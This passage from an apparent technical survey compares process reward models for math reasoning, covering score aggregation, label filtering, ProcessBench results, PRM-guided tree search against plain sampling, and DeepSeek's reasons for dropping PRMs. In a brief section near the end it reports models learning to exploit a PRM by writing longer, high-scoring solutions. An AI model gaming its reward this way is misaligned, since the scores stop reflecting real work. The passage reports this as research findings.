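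A simpler explanation may apply to a PRM trained on rollouts. Its scores estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, which should keep falling after a mistake as fewer opportunities remain to correct it. The last step would then often get the lowest score, even if the PRM had detected the mistake earlier.

### Minimum, product or last score

The rule for combining step scores into one number can decide which solution wins. Suppose a PRM scores three four-step solutions as follows:

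| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.95, 0.55, 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.48 | **0.97** |
| B | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | **0.80** | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.90, 0.70, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.70 | **0.54** | 0.95 |

The right rule depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the chance that a step is valid given the earlier ones, they should be multiplied, as in Lightman and colleagues' PRM. C is then the best choice, at 54%. B has no especially doubtful step, but any of its four steps could be wrong.

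The minimum suits the same kind of score when the doubts about each step are not independent. If all four of B's scores reflect a single doubt, such as whether the solver understood the question, the product counts that doubt four times. The product also penalises length. Twenty steps at 0.97 each give 0.54, the same as C, although no single step looks suspicious.

Each score learned from rollouts instead estimates the chance that the final answer will be right. In solution A, the estimate fell to 0.55 after the third step and rose to 0.97 after the fourth. The last estimate takes the whole solution into account, so it replaces the earlier ones. Multiplying solution B's four estimates of 80% would give 41%, which doesn't estimate anything useful.

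Zhang and colleagues accordingly recommend the last score for PRMs trained on rollouts, and the product or minimum for those trained on human or judge labels. Their best-of-8 results support this only in part:

| PRM | Minimum | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 65.6% | 64.9% | 64.7% |
| Rollouts, Qwen's model on Math-Shepherd data | 64.9% | 64.3% | 65.4% |
| Rollouts, published Math-Shepherd model | 64.5% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
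| Rollouts, RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 63.5% | 64.9% | 63.1% |

Using the last step's score worked best for one of these three rollout-trained PRMs and worst for the other two. Evidently, a trained model doesn't always behave as one would expect from the meaning of its labels. A developer can reuse the same step scores with each rule, and so can test all three rules on a small set of problems with known answers.

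### Keeping the labels on which two methods agree

Rollouts and judge models tend to make different mistakes. Rollouts can mislabel a step because of what happens after it, while a judge model examines the step itself but may overlook an error. Zhang and colleagues therefore used *consensus filtering*, which keeps a solution only if both methods place the first error at the same step.

About 40% of the 860,000 samples remained after filtering. A PRM trained on this subset did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Best-of-8 accuracy hardly changed.

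The filter kept half of a larger set of 3 million samples. Hard and soft labels worked about equally well on this set before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. The researchers argue that soft labels penalise valid steps because the rest of the problem is difficult, and that eight completions give only a rough estimate of the success rate. They also varied the number of successful completions needed to count a step as correct. Requiring only one worked best, and results worsened as the threshold rose.

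The team then used the filter to train two PRMs for release. The table compares them with the team's 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model. For ProcessBench, the researchers applied that model to each prefix in turn.

| Selector | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality vote | 66.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6% | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3% | 78.3 |
| Outcome reward model, 72B | 68.9% | 38.9 |

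The 7B model beat voting on all seven benchmarks and located the mistake in 53.9% of the solutions with right answers but wrong steps. It improved selection much less than checking, closing only 1.4 points of the 8.5-point gap between voting and coverage. The two 72B models differ by nearly 40 points on ProcessBench but by only 0.4 points in best-of-8.

Filtering probably accounts for only part of the rise to 73.5. On the 860,000 samples, filtering only brought the PRM to about the level of the judge-labeled one, which scored 46.5. Much of the remaining gain likely came from a larger training set.

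The lead over voting also depends on which model writes the solutions and how many it writes. With eight solutions from a 72B solver, the 7B PRM scored 69.9%, against 70.2% for the vote and 70.7% for the 72B PRM. With 64 solutions from the 7B solver, on a slightly different set of benchmarks, the vote scored 56.3%, the 7B PRM 56.1% and the 72B PRM 59.2%. The outcome reward model scored highest in that second test, at 60.5%.

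The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview matched the small PRM's 67.6% without any special training when it compared the eight solutions in a knockout tournament of seven comparisons. Accuracy was 65.3% when it instead marked each step as right or wrong and the solution with the largest share of right steps won.

### Learning where the mistake is from the final answer

Consensus filtering still needs rollouts and a judge model for every training solution. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both by training a PRM only on whether the final answer is right. They assumed that a solution is wrong exactly when at least one step is wrong.

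The most direct approach is to have the model estimate the probability that each prefix contains an error, and train the highest of these estimates to match the outcome. When Jia and colleagues tried this, the PRM quickly turned into an outcome reward model. The last prefix contains the entire solution, so its score alone can predict the outcome, and the scores of the earlier prefixes became meaningless.

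They therefore replaced the maximum with a weighted average. If p is the estimated error probability of a prefix, its weight is proportional to

e^(p/α),

where a small α brings the result close to the maximum and a large one brings it close to an ordinary average. For estimates of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the maximum is 0.9 and the ordinary average 0.475. With α = 1 the result is 0.61. The most suspicious prefixes count most, but every prefix affects the result, so the model can't ignore the early ones.

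With α = 1, a 7B model trained this way scored 40.2 on ProcessBench. The best alternative trained on the same solutions scored 38.1, and a PRM using Math-Shepherd's step labels scored 27.8. This is an improvement for training without step labels, but it only matches Qwen's first rollout-trained PRMs and is far below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got from human labels. Jia and colleagues also chose α using the MATH part of ProcessBench, so the method relied on some step labels, though not for training.

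In best-of-N on 500 MATH problems, the model averaged 55.2% across three older solvers, compared with 50.2% for voting. SCAN, a method that cleans up rollout labels, averaged 54.2%, although it scored only 29.1 on ProcessBench.

In another experiment, the weighted average nearly matched a PRM trained on individual step labels. But for this experiment, the researchers derived each solution's label from PRM800K's human step labels, so a solution with a wrong step counted as wrong even if its final answer was right. Checking final answers against an ordinary answer key wouldn't catch such errors, and Jia and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method.

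### How much a step inherits from the one before

Gan and colleagues trained a 4B model to estimate breaks and repairs. It averaged 74.4% in best-of-N, just ahead of Qwen's 7B PRM at 74.1%, but scored 65.8 on ProcessBench, where Qwen's model scored 70.5.

Training without the human labels lowered the best-of-N result by only 0.2 points but lowered the ProcessBench score by 9.6 points. So final-answer labels were almost enough for choosing solutions, but finding mistakes still required labels on individual steps.

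The researchers attribute their gains to linking each step's score to the previous one. The strength of this link is

1 − break − repair,

which gives the change in the new score when the old one rises from 0 to 1. In the trained model its median was only 0.092. Raising the previous score from 0.1 to 0.9 would therefore typically raise the next one by about 0.07. Most of the score comes from a fresh reading of the prefix, and little from the score before it. The link did matter during training, however. When the researchers stopped the final-answer labels from influencing the estimates for earlier steps, the ProcessBench score fell by 4.0 points.

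### Scores meant to be comparable across solutions

Another approach builds the product rule into training. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, a conference paper from ICLR 2026, have a model estimate h, the chance that a step is the first to go irrecoverably wrong, given that no earlier step has. The score of a solution with T steps is

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T),

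the probability that no step goes wrong. Training pushes this product towards 1 for solutions with right answers and towards 0 for the others. For wrong solutions, it also teaches the model where the first mistake is.

To test whether a score of 0.7 means the same for any solution to any problem, the researchers pooled the solutions to all problems, ranked them by score and measured how well the ranking put correct solutions at the top, where 1 is perfect. Their method got 0.850 on GSM-Plus, a variant of GSM8K, and 0.801 on MATH. An ordinary PRM got 0.845 and 0.781, so its scores were already almost as comparable across problems.

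The best-of-N results were mixed. With a 3B reward model on MATH, the new method scored 53.0% with 8 solutions, compared with 54.2% for the ordinary PRM, and 56.6% with 128 solutions, compared with 54.6%. The ordinary PRM was trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels but rated each solution by its lowest step score, which may not have been the best rule for it.

Marking where mistakes occurred in the training solutions was essential. With final-answer labels alone, accuracy fell from 47.0% with 8 solutions to 38.2% with 128. Marking the first mistake in just 10% of the wrong training solutions raised these figures to 52.4% and 47.6%.

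Gan and colleagues later trained a version of this model on their own mixture of labels. It scored 46.3 on ProcessBench, about ten points below an ordinary PRM trained on the human labels alone. Part of the reason may be that the method assumes a solution never recovers from a mistake.

### One score for the past and one for the future

Instead of making one number serve both purposes, Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, train a model with two outputs. One estimates whether the steps so far are correct, using labels from the language model DeepSeek-V3. The other estimates whether the final answer will be right. The combined score is

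correctness + β × chance of success,

where β sets the weight of the second part. In the multiplication example, adding up seventeen 24s might score 0.95 for correctness and 0.20 for success, and the opening with the false remark 0.10 and 0.90. With β = 1, the valid but laborious opening wins by 1.15 to 1.00. With β = 2, the false one wins by 1.90 to 1.35. The plain split, at 0.95 and 0.90, beats both either way. The formula therefore helps most when some candidate is good in both respects, and otherwise β decides which fault matters more.

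Using the two outputs together raised average best-of-N accuracy by 1.1 to 2.6 points over an ordinary PRM, depending on the underlying model. The gain was larger with bigger pools of solutions. When a 7B model chose among 128 solutions to each MATH problem, accuracy was 62.4% with the combined score and 60.3% with the ordinary PRM. With 512 solutions, the figures were 63.4% and 58.4%, so the ordinary PRM got worse as the pool grew. These results don't include ProcessBench, but on PRMBench, another test of error detection, the combined model did better than either kind of score alone.

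### ProcessBench results in late 2026

A PRM normally scores a step using only that step and the ones before it. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) also gives it the later steps and its own judgments of the earlier ones. A step that looks strange may make sense once the solution uses it. In the paper's analysis, the model flagged the wrong step in 37.6% of cases without the later steps and in 15.7% with them. This requires no extra generation when the solutions are already complete, as in best-of-N. During a search, the program must first complete each candidate partial solution to provide the later steps.

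The table places their November 2026 results beside earlier ones.

| Model | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| o1-mini, prompted | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 |
| GPRM-14B | 75.8 |
| GPRM-4B | 74.3 |
| GenPRM-7B | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 |
| Gan and colleagues, 4B | 65.8 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K, 7B | 56.5 |
| Jia and colleagues, 7B | 40.2 |

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues report an advance of 5.4 points over strong baselines, which is their 14B model's lead over R-PRM, a 7B model that scored 70.4. GenPRM, also a 7B model, is only 1.5 points behind the 14B model, and Qwen's larger PRM from January 2025 still scores higher than the 14B model. The clearest progress is in reducing model size, since their 4B version matches the 7B GenPRM.

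Differences of a point or two mean little when they come from separate tests. Qwen's 7B PRM scored 73.5 when its developers tested it and 70.5 when Gan and colleagues did, almost entirely because its score on the MATH part fell from 77.6 to 67.3. Gan and colleagues' own model scored 71.5 on that part, which is above the score they measured for Qwen's model but below the one Qwen's developers reported.

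OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model with no special training for this test, scored highest, at 87.9. It and the other general models in Zhang, Jiao and colleagues' ProcessBench comparison date from 2024. Reasoning models have become far better at mathematics since then, so the best of them could probably score well above 87.9 today.

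## Tree search guided by step scores, compared with plain sampling

ProcessBench and best-of-N test a reward model on finished solutions, but developers also use step scores to guide a search through unfinished ones. Two sets of experiments from 2025 compared this guided search with plain sampling of independent attempts.

### From one path to 32

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested the effect of enlarging a guided beam search. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, to solve GSM8K and MATH problems. They guided the search with either a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels or a value model of the kind Yu and Wang helped introduce in 2023.

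The search kept b prefixes after each step and sampled eight continuations of each. With b = 4, it scored 32 candidates per step and ended with four complete solutions. The researchers compared the coverage of the search's b solutions with that of b independent attempts, for values of b from 1 to 32.

Guided search started well ahead of plain sampling. With a single path, PRM guidance raised coverage on GSM8K by more than 20 points. But plain sampling improved faster, was ahead by the time 16 paths were sampled, and led by about 5 points at 32 paths. On MATH, PRM-guided search ended nearly 30 points behind. When the value model guided the search, plain sampling overtook it on MATH at four paths and led by about 20 points at 32.

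Comparing the methods by the number of finished solutions favours the search, because this ignores the candidate steps it discards. At b = 1, the search chose each step from eight candidates, while a single attempt wrote each step once, so some of the search's early lead came from extra computation. At b = 32, the search sampled 256 candidates per step, about eight times as many as 32 independent attempts would write, and still solved fewer problems.

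The next table gives the search's lead over plain sampling for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points of coverage. MATH problems range from Level 1, the easiest, to Level 5. For the last two rows, the researchers left the tested level out of the training data.

| Problems | Value model, 1 path | Value model, 32 paths | PRM, 1 path | PRM, 32 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
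| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, not in training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With one path, search helped most on Levels 2 to 4. Yu and colleagues note that Snell and colleagues (2024) also found the largest benefit on problems of moderate difficulty. With 32 paths, search fell furthest behind plain sampling on the harder levels, where it ought to be most useful. Leaving a level out of training widened the value model's deficit by 6.5 points on Level 4 and 8.9 on Level 5. For the PRM, the difference was only 2.3 and 1.3 points, so unfamiliar problems explain little of its deficit.

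When no program can recognise a correct answer, search may do better than its coverage suggests. Suppose 32 independent attempts at each of ten problems include the right answer on nine, but it is the most common answer on only five. A search whose paths all descend from a few prefixes might get nearly every path right on six problems and every path wrong on the other four. Its coverage would be 30 percentage points lower, but a plurality vote would pick the right answer on six problems instead of five. Yu and colleagues measured only coverage, so their results don't show which method gives more right answers once a single answer is chosen for each problem.

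Paths that share a prefix tend to be alike. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, measured this in a beam search on GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared continuations of the same prefix by converting each one into a vector that represents its meaning. Most pairs had a similarity above 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. Continuations that were more alike tended to reach fewer different final answers. A wider beam therefore adds less variety than the same number of fresh attempts.

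### How valid prefixes get lost

To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues examined every step of the value-model-guided search with b = 8, which kept eight of 64 candidate prefixes each time. They counted a prefix as valid if at least one rollout from it reached the right answer, using 4 rollouts per prefix on GSM8K and 16 on MATH. They attributed a failure to generation if the model had written no valid prefix at some step, and to selection if it had written at least one but the search had kept none.

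Selection accounted for 84% to 89% of the failures on GSM8K, 77% to 80% on MATH, and 81% to 84% on the levels left out of training. The researchers expected a similar split for the PRM but did not report one.

Some of these failures may come from the labelling rather than the value model. Suppose the generator has only a 1% chance of finishing correctly from any of the 64 candidate prefixes. Sixteen rollouts from each would then find a success for about 15% of the prefixes, or nine or ten. Eight prefixes picked at random would miss all of these about a quarter of the time, and the analysis would count a selection failure even though all 64 were equally good. This probably matters most on the hardest problems.

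A separate test of the first step supports the researchers' explanation. They sampled up to 256 opening steps per problem. With more samples, more problems had at least one valid opening, but both kinds of verifier became only slightly better at keeping one, and sometimes worse. Keeping 16 prefixes instead of 2 narrowed the gap without closing it. Across the whole search, failures occurred mostly at steps where few candidates were valid.

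A search has to keep a valid path at every step. If it has a 95% chance of doing so each time, the chance that it still has a valid path is only 60% after ten steps and 36% after 20. To have a 90% chance after ten steps, it would need about a 99% chance at each one. Independent attempts avoid this risk because no verifier can stop them before they finish.

Yu and colleagues tried relying less on the scores. Instead of always keeping the eight highest-scoring prefixes, the program drew them at random, with probabilities proportional to

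e^(score / T).

The higher the temperature T, the less the draw favours high scores. With T = 10, a prefix scored 0.9 is only 1.08 times as likely to be drawn as one scored 0.1. This nearly even draw kept a valid prefix more often than taking the value model's top eight did, by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on both of the levels left out of training. One likely reason is that the top eight are often variations on a single idea, so all eight fail if that idea is wrong.

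Yu and colleagues also completed each prefix once and had the same value model score the finished solution. Ranking prefixes by this later score alone improved selection by 1.7 to 6.0 points. Giving the earlier score equal weight reduced the improvement in every case and made selection on MATH slightly worse than before. They tested both remedies on individual selection steps, not on complete searches.

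### One Qwen model on 23 benchmarks

In the other set of experiments, reported in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with the 7B PRM that the Qwen team had released for it. They averaged each method's final-answer accuracy over 23 mathematics benchmarks and recorded how many tokens it generated.

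| Method | Accuracy | Tokens, relative to best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, last step's score | 72.7% | 1.0 |
| Beam search, 4 prefixes, summed scores | 71.9% | 2.6 |
| Greedy search, best of 6 next steps | 71.6% | 0.7 |
| Plurality vote over 8 | 71.4% | 1.0 |
| Greedy search, best of 20 next steps | 71.2% | 2.3 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 10.9 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 8.0 |
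| Coverage of 8 attempts | 79.8% | 1.0 |

No search method beat best-of-8 on average. The small differences between best-of-8 and both beam search and MCTS were not statistically significant, but both searches used more tokens. Only greedy search with six candidates used fewer tokens than best-of-8. It used a third fewer and scored only 1.1 points lower.

One benchmark accounts for MCTS's low average. On MMLU STEM, which has multiple-choice questions, MCTS scored 31.7%, while best-of-8 scored 74.0%. On the other 22 benchmarks, MCTS averaged 73.0% and best-of-8 72.6%. MCTS also had the best result on six benchmarks, more than any other method.

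Search looked most useful on the hardest problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, MCTS solved seven and best-of-8 solved four, while at least one of the eight attempts was correct on six. On AIME 2024, beam search solved nine and best-of-8 solved five, while at least one of the eight attempts was correct on seven. The searches therefore solved some problems that all eight attempts got wrong. However, the numbers are small, and MCTS generated enough tokens for nearly 90 independent attempts, which would probably have included correct answers to more problems too.

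### Scores early in a solution

Cinquin and colleagues then measured how closely the PRM's scores tracked the correctness of the final answer. Near the end of a solution the correlation was about 0.5, which means the scores accounted for about 25% of the variance in correctness. Ten steps earlier the correlation was about 0.37, which accounts for about 14%.

Part of this decline is unavoidable. If a prefix has a true success rate of 60%, even a perfect value model can only score it 0.6, and whether the solution succeeds depends on chance in the later steps. The decline therefore doesn't prove that the PRM judges early steps badly, but a search still has to make its early choices with less information. The correlations also mix solutions to different problems, so they partly reflect which problems are easy rather than which prefix to keep within a problem.

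Weak early scores do more damage to some algorithms than to others:

- Best-of-8 uses the scores only after the solutions are complete. Its best version used the last score alone.
- The version of MCTS in this experiment completed each new prefix with a rollout and averaged the PRM's scores for the finished solutions, so it also avoided the early scores. It paid for this with many more tokens.
- Beam search relies on early scores but keeps four prefixes, so a good one can survive a mediocre score.
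- Greedy search keeps one prefix, and a single wrong choice can ruin the solution.

Another problem with greedy best-first search is that it has to compare short prefixes with long ones, because it always extends the highest-scoring prefix anywhere in the tree. Suppose four opening steps score 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.94, and every continuation of the first scores 0.93. The program will extend the other three openings before any of those continuations. This could explain why the search reached a final answer only 52.7% of the time. An adjusted version, intended to favour deeper prefixes, raised this to 57.1% and accuracy to 48.1%.

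If the scores were good estimates of value, looking harder for a high-scoring step should help. It did not. Raising the number of candidates in greedy search from 6 to 20 more than tripled the tokens, while average accuracy slipped from 71.6% to 71.2%. Cinquin and colleagues also designed a search that decides for itself when to stop sampling. If m is the best score so far and f is the unknown score of the next candidate, it samples again as long as

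expected value of max(0, f − m) > c,

where c is the cost of another sample. Suppose the next score is equally likely to be 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 or 0.95, and c is 0.05. With a best score of 0.80, the expected improvement is (0.10 + 0.15) / 4 = 0.0625, so the program continues. With a best score of 0.90, it is 0.0125, so the program stops. This rule would be close to ideal for a reliable score. With the actual PRM it reached 70.5% at a fixed cost and 71.4% when the cost rose during the search, both significantly below best-of-8.

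The scores were also less reliable on unfamiliar material. The Qwen team had trained the PRM on GSM8K and MATH problems, and its scores correlated better with correctness on these two benchmarks than on the other 21 combined. Counting back from the last step, this gap lasted for about 30 steps, by which point both correlations were low. The correlation for the last score was 0.71 on MATH and nearly as high, 0.70, on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems outside the training data. It was only 0.36 on MMLU STEM and 0.14 on CARP, another mathematics benchmark.

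These findings come from a single model and its PRM. The researchers expect the same result with other PRMs with the same weaknesses, but search could still do better with a different score.

### Results in favour of search

Chen, Wang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (AAAI 2026). They compared MCTS, beam search, best-of-N and plurality voting on mathematics problems while varying the number of solutions generated per question. As this number grew, MCTS was the most accurate, followed by beam search, best-of-N and voting. When they limited running time instead, best-of-N led at first and MCTS overtook it once there was enough time. They show the results only as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

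The choice of problems may explain some of the disagreement with Cinquin and colleagues. Chen and colleagues built their PRM's training data from PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, and ran the comparison on similar problems from MATH-500 and PRM800K. In Cinquin and colleagues' experiment, MCTS also slightly beat best-of-8 on MATH (by 0.9 points) and GSM8K (by 0.3 points). Search seems to do best on problems similar to those the PRM was trained on.

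But a PRM can still work in a subject it wasn't trained on. Chen and colleagues trained one 72B PRM on mathematics and another on programming, and used each to choose among programs. On LiveCodeBench, the mathematics PRM raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct from 14.2% to 22.6%, compared with 18.7% for the programming PRM and 15.6% for voting. With the stronger QwQ-32B-Preview, both PRMs raised accuracy from 36.1% to 41.9%. These tests only required the PRMs to choose among programs, which is easier than guiding a search.

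Wei and colleagues report that MCTS methods often gain 10% to 40% over greedy decoding in mathematics and programming. Greedy decoding produces a single answer by choosing the most probable token at each step, so the comparison doesn't show whether search beats sampling several answers with the same amount of compute.

In most tree searches, information passes between branches only through the scores. *PRISM-MCTS* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a system from Tencent, stores high-scoring and low-scoring steps in two shared lists and shows the model the lessons from both when it extends any branch. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, this raised accuracy on the hardest MATH problems from 75.1% for a single prompt to 93.3%, and on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%.

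However, an earlier PRM-guided search, ReST-MCTS*, scored 20.0% on AIME 2025 with the same model, far below the single prompt. MCTS-RAG, which adds document retrieval to MCTS and chooses among the resulting paths by voting, scored 94.0% and 66.7%, slightly better than the new system on both sets. The gains thus depend heavily on the rest of the design, and a PRM wasn't necessary.

### Training scores on usefulness

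If a search needs to know which prefixes lead to right answers, one remedy is to train the score for exactly that. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, define the *gain* of a prefix as

success rate with the prefix − success rate without it.

The researchers measured how much a solution prefix helped six small models, which averaged 2 billion parameters. Each model made eight attempts to finish the solution from the prefix and eight to solve the problem from scratch. The researchers rescaled the gains to be comparable across models, averaged them, and used the averages to build 280,000 comparisons between two prefixes for the same problem. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to give the better prefix in each pair the higher score.

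Suppose a small model solves a problem in two of eight attempts from scratch, in five of eight with prefix A, and in four of eight with prefix B. The gains are 37.5 and 25 points. They differ by 12.5 points, just as the two success rates do, because the same from-scratch rate is subtracted from both. Gain therefore ranks prefixes to the same problem in the same order as continuation value. Measuring gain with several different models and training on direct comparisons could improve that ranking.

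Half of the trajectory pairs came from the same generator and half from different ones. When prefixes came from different solutions, their lengths had to be within 5% of each other so that the model couldn't succeed by preferring longer text. The researchers cut off every solution before its final answer so that the score couldn't depend on the answer alone.

They compared their score in beam search with scores from three other models: an ordinary process reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, a value-style model trained on the same prefixes as their own, and the model from *Linking Process to Outcome*, which estimates where a solution first goes wrong. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated the solutions to 500 MATH problems.

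| Score guiding the search | N = 4 | N = 20 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 43.2% | 40.0% | 23.0% |
| Value-style model | 42.8% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| *Linking Process to Outcome* | 50.2% | 57.8% | 65.6% |
| Gain-trained model | 57.4% | 68.0% | 73.6% |

A larger search nearly halved accuracy with the ordinary PRM but raised it by 16 points with the gain-trained model. The value-style model used the same prefixes as the gain-trained model, so the gain-trained model's advantage over it must come mostly from how Zhou and colleagues measured usefulness and taught it to the model. The contrast was milder with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, where increasing N from 4 to 100 raised accuracy from 66.4% to 69.2% with the PRM and from 71.8% to 78.0% with the gain-trained model.

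Results from Kang and colleagues allow a rough comparison with plain sampling. Using the same Llama model, they got 63.4% on MATH from a plurality vote over 64 attempts, and 49.1% from the first readable answer. Compared with these results, search with the ordinary PRM was worse than not searching, and search with the new score was better than voting. The two experiments used different settings, so the margin of about ten points is uncertain.

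A step's usefulness still depends on which model finishes the solution. When Zhou and colleagues gave more weight to the weaker of the six small models, the score became better at selecting solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and worse at selecting those by the stronger Qwen2.5-32B. Giving more weight to the stronger small models had the opposite effect. The method reduces the work of labelling, but its training data still required about 6.7 million completions and problems with known answers.

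### Searching only where it may help

Other work from 2026 keeps the existing kinds of score and changes how much computation the search uses at each step. Huang and colleagues adjusted this amount according to how similar the candidates for the next step are. If the candidates are nearly the same, their continuations will probably be redundant, so the program keeps fewer of them and extends each fewer times. If they differ, it uses the full computation budget. The program still uses the original score to choose which candidates to keep.

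With Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, this cut a confidence-guided MCTS from 134,000 to 14,000 tokens per problem, while accuracy rose from 88% to 89%. That was the largest reduction in the main comparison. For PRM-guided beam search on the same problems, token use fell by 23% and accuracy fell from 86.3% to 86.0%. Reducing the tokens a wasteful search uses is helpful, but it doesn't show that the search was worth running.

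The same experiments also show that MCTS is not always better than beam search. On AIME 2024 with Qwen3-32B and a PRM, beam search scored 33.3% and MCTS 16.0%, even though MCTS used nearly twice as many tokens.

A PRM can also estimate how far to trust its own score. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, start from the fact that rollout labels are small samples. Their model predicts a success probability μ and a second number κ, which is larger when the prediction is more reliable. The uncertainty of the score is

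√(μ × (1 − μ) / (κ + 1)).

With μ = 0.8, a κ of 3 gives an uncertainty of 0.20, and a κ of 63 gives 0.05. Training rewards the model for assigning a high probability to the exact number of successful rollouts. It penalizes wrong predictions more when they are confident.

The researchers use a range around each solution's score to decide when best-of-N can stop. The program samples a small batch of solutions and returns the highest-scoring one if the bottom of its range is above the top of every other range. Suppose the two highest scores are 0.85 and 0.75. With ranges of ±0.03, the program stops because 0.82 is above 0.78. With ranges of ±0.08, it continues because 0.77 is below 0.83. It takes the most promising of the other solutions, cuts it off before its first doubtful step, and samples new endings from there. This is a small tree search that starts only when the top solution's range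 overlaps another.

On problems that combine text with images, the method was more accurate than ordinary best-of-16 and used up to 33.6% fewer tokens. Even without the stopping rule, the new scores improved best-of-16 selection by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 points over a standard PRM, depending on the underlying model. Li and colleagues obtained the reliability estimate from the same rollouts used for ordinary labels, so it adds little computation during training.

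### Why DeepSeek gave up PRMs and tree search

While researchers were refining guided search, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many solutions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For mathematics and programming, DeepSeek used simple rules to set the reward, comparing the final answer with the answer key or running tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two other approaches that the developers tried early on and abandoned.

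The developers gave three reasons for abandoning process reward models (PRMs). First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a model trained against a PRM learns to exploit it, and retraining the PRM to keep up takes more computation and complicates the process. The developers accepted that PRMs are good at ranking finished responses and can help to guide a search, but judged these advantages small compared with the extra computation PRMs require during large-scale training.

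Zhou and colleagues saw the third problem on a small scale. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on an ordinary PRM's scores alone, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, as the model learned to write longer solutions that scored well. It averaged 47.9%, against 55.2% after training on final answers. When they used their gain-trained score alone, accuracy did not collapse and averaged 57.2%, so the objection may apply more to the usual PRMs than to step scores in general. DeepSeek's models were up to about 100 times as large, so this result may not carry over to them.

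DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search, following AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which learned board games by repeatedly searching and then training on what the search found. The developers split answers into steps, used a value model to guide the search, and trained both the solver and the value model on the results. They had two problems. There are far more ways to continue a text than moves in a chess position, and when they limited the number of extensions per node, the search could get stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. The search also relied on the value model at every step, and they found it hard to train one accurate enough for each round to improve on the last.

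The report gives no figures for these failed attempts. It also says that they don't rule out the methods as a way to produce good reasoning models, and that MCTS can improve answers when paired with a value model that is already trained. The negative result is therefore more about repeated self-improvement through search than about using search to answer a question.

*DeepSeek-R1* points to a problem with scoring any unfinished solution. A reasoning model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so the early text is a poor guide to the final result. A search that drops a path because of a wrong step also loses any correction that might have followed.

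### Search after reasoning models

A model like R1 does much of what a tree search does, but within one trajectory. It tries an approach, finds a flaw, goes back and tries another. On AIME 2024, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a single attempt, while voting over 64 attempts raised the score of GPT-4o, an ordinary model, only from 9.3% to 13.4%. A 32B model that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions scored 72.6% in one attempt. On the same exam, Huang and colleagues' guided searches, which used Qwen3-32B as an ordinary model, scored between 16% and 40%.

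Voting over 64 attempts still raised R1's score from 79.8% to 86.7%, and coverage was 90.0%. That gap between the vote and coverage is one problem on a 30-problem exam, so a better selector could have gained very little. A search could still find solutions that none of the 64 attempts contained. The developers mention both MCTS and voting as possible complements to long reasoning, but they report a result only for voting.

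Tree search has returned as a part of training. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses MCTS in reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, so finished solutions in the tree get a true reward rather than a learned score. The search selects promising prefixes from the whole tree instead of starting from the root each time. Training also uses failed solutions. Choosing the failed solution in which the model was most confident gave average accuracy 0.86 points higher than choosing one at random, and 1.05 points higher than choosing the one in which it was least confident. The search and the answer key are needed only during training, and the finished model can answer in a single attempt.

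There is no comparable evidence that step-guided search has come back into use for answering questions with the strongest reasoning models. The experiments from 2026 mostly used small models, or ordinary ones from 2024 and 2025, which have more to gain from outside guidance. In an August 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues recommend tree search mainly for tasks where final answers can be checked reliably.

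## Wrong answers that receive the highest score

A beam search can lose accuracy as it grows because it discards prefixes that would have led to right answers. Best-of-N keeps every solution until the end, but it can also lose accuracy as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that outscores all the right ones.

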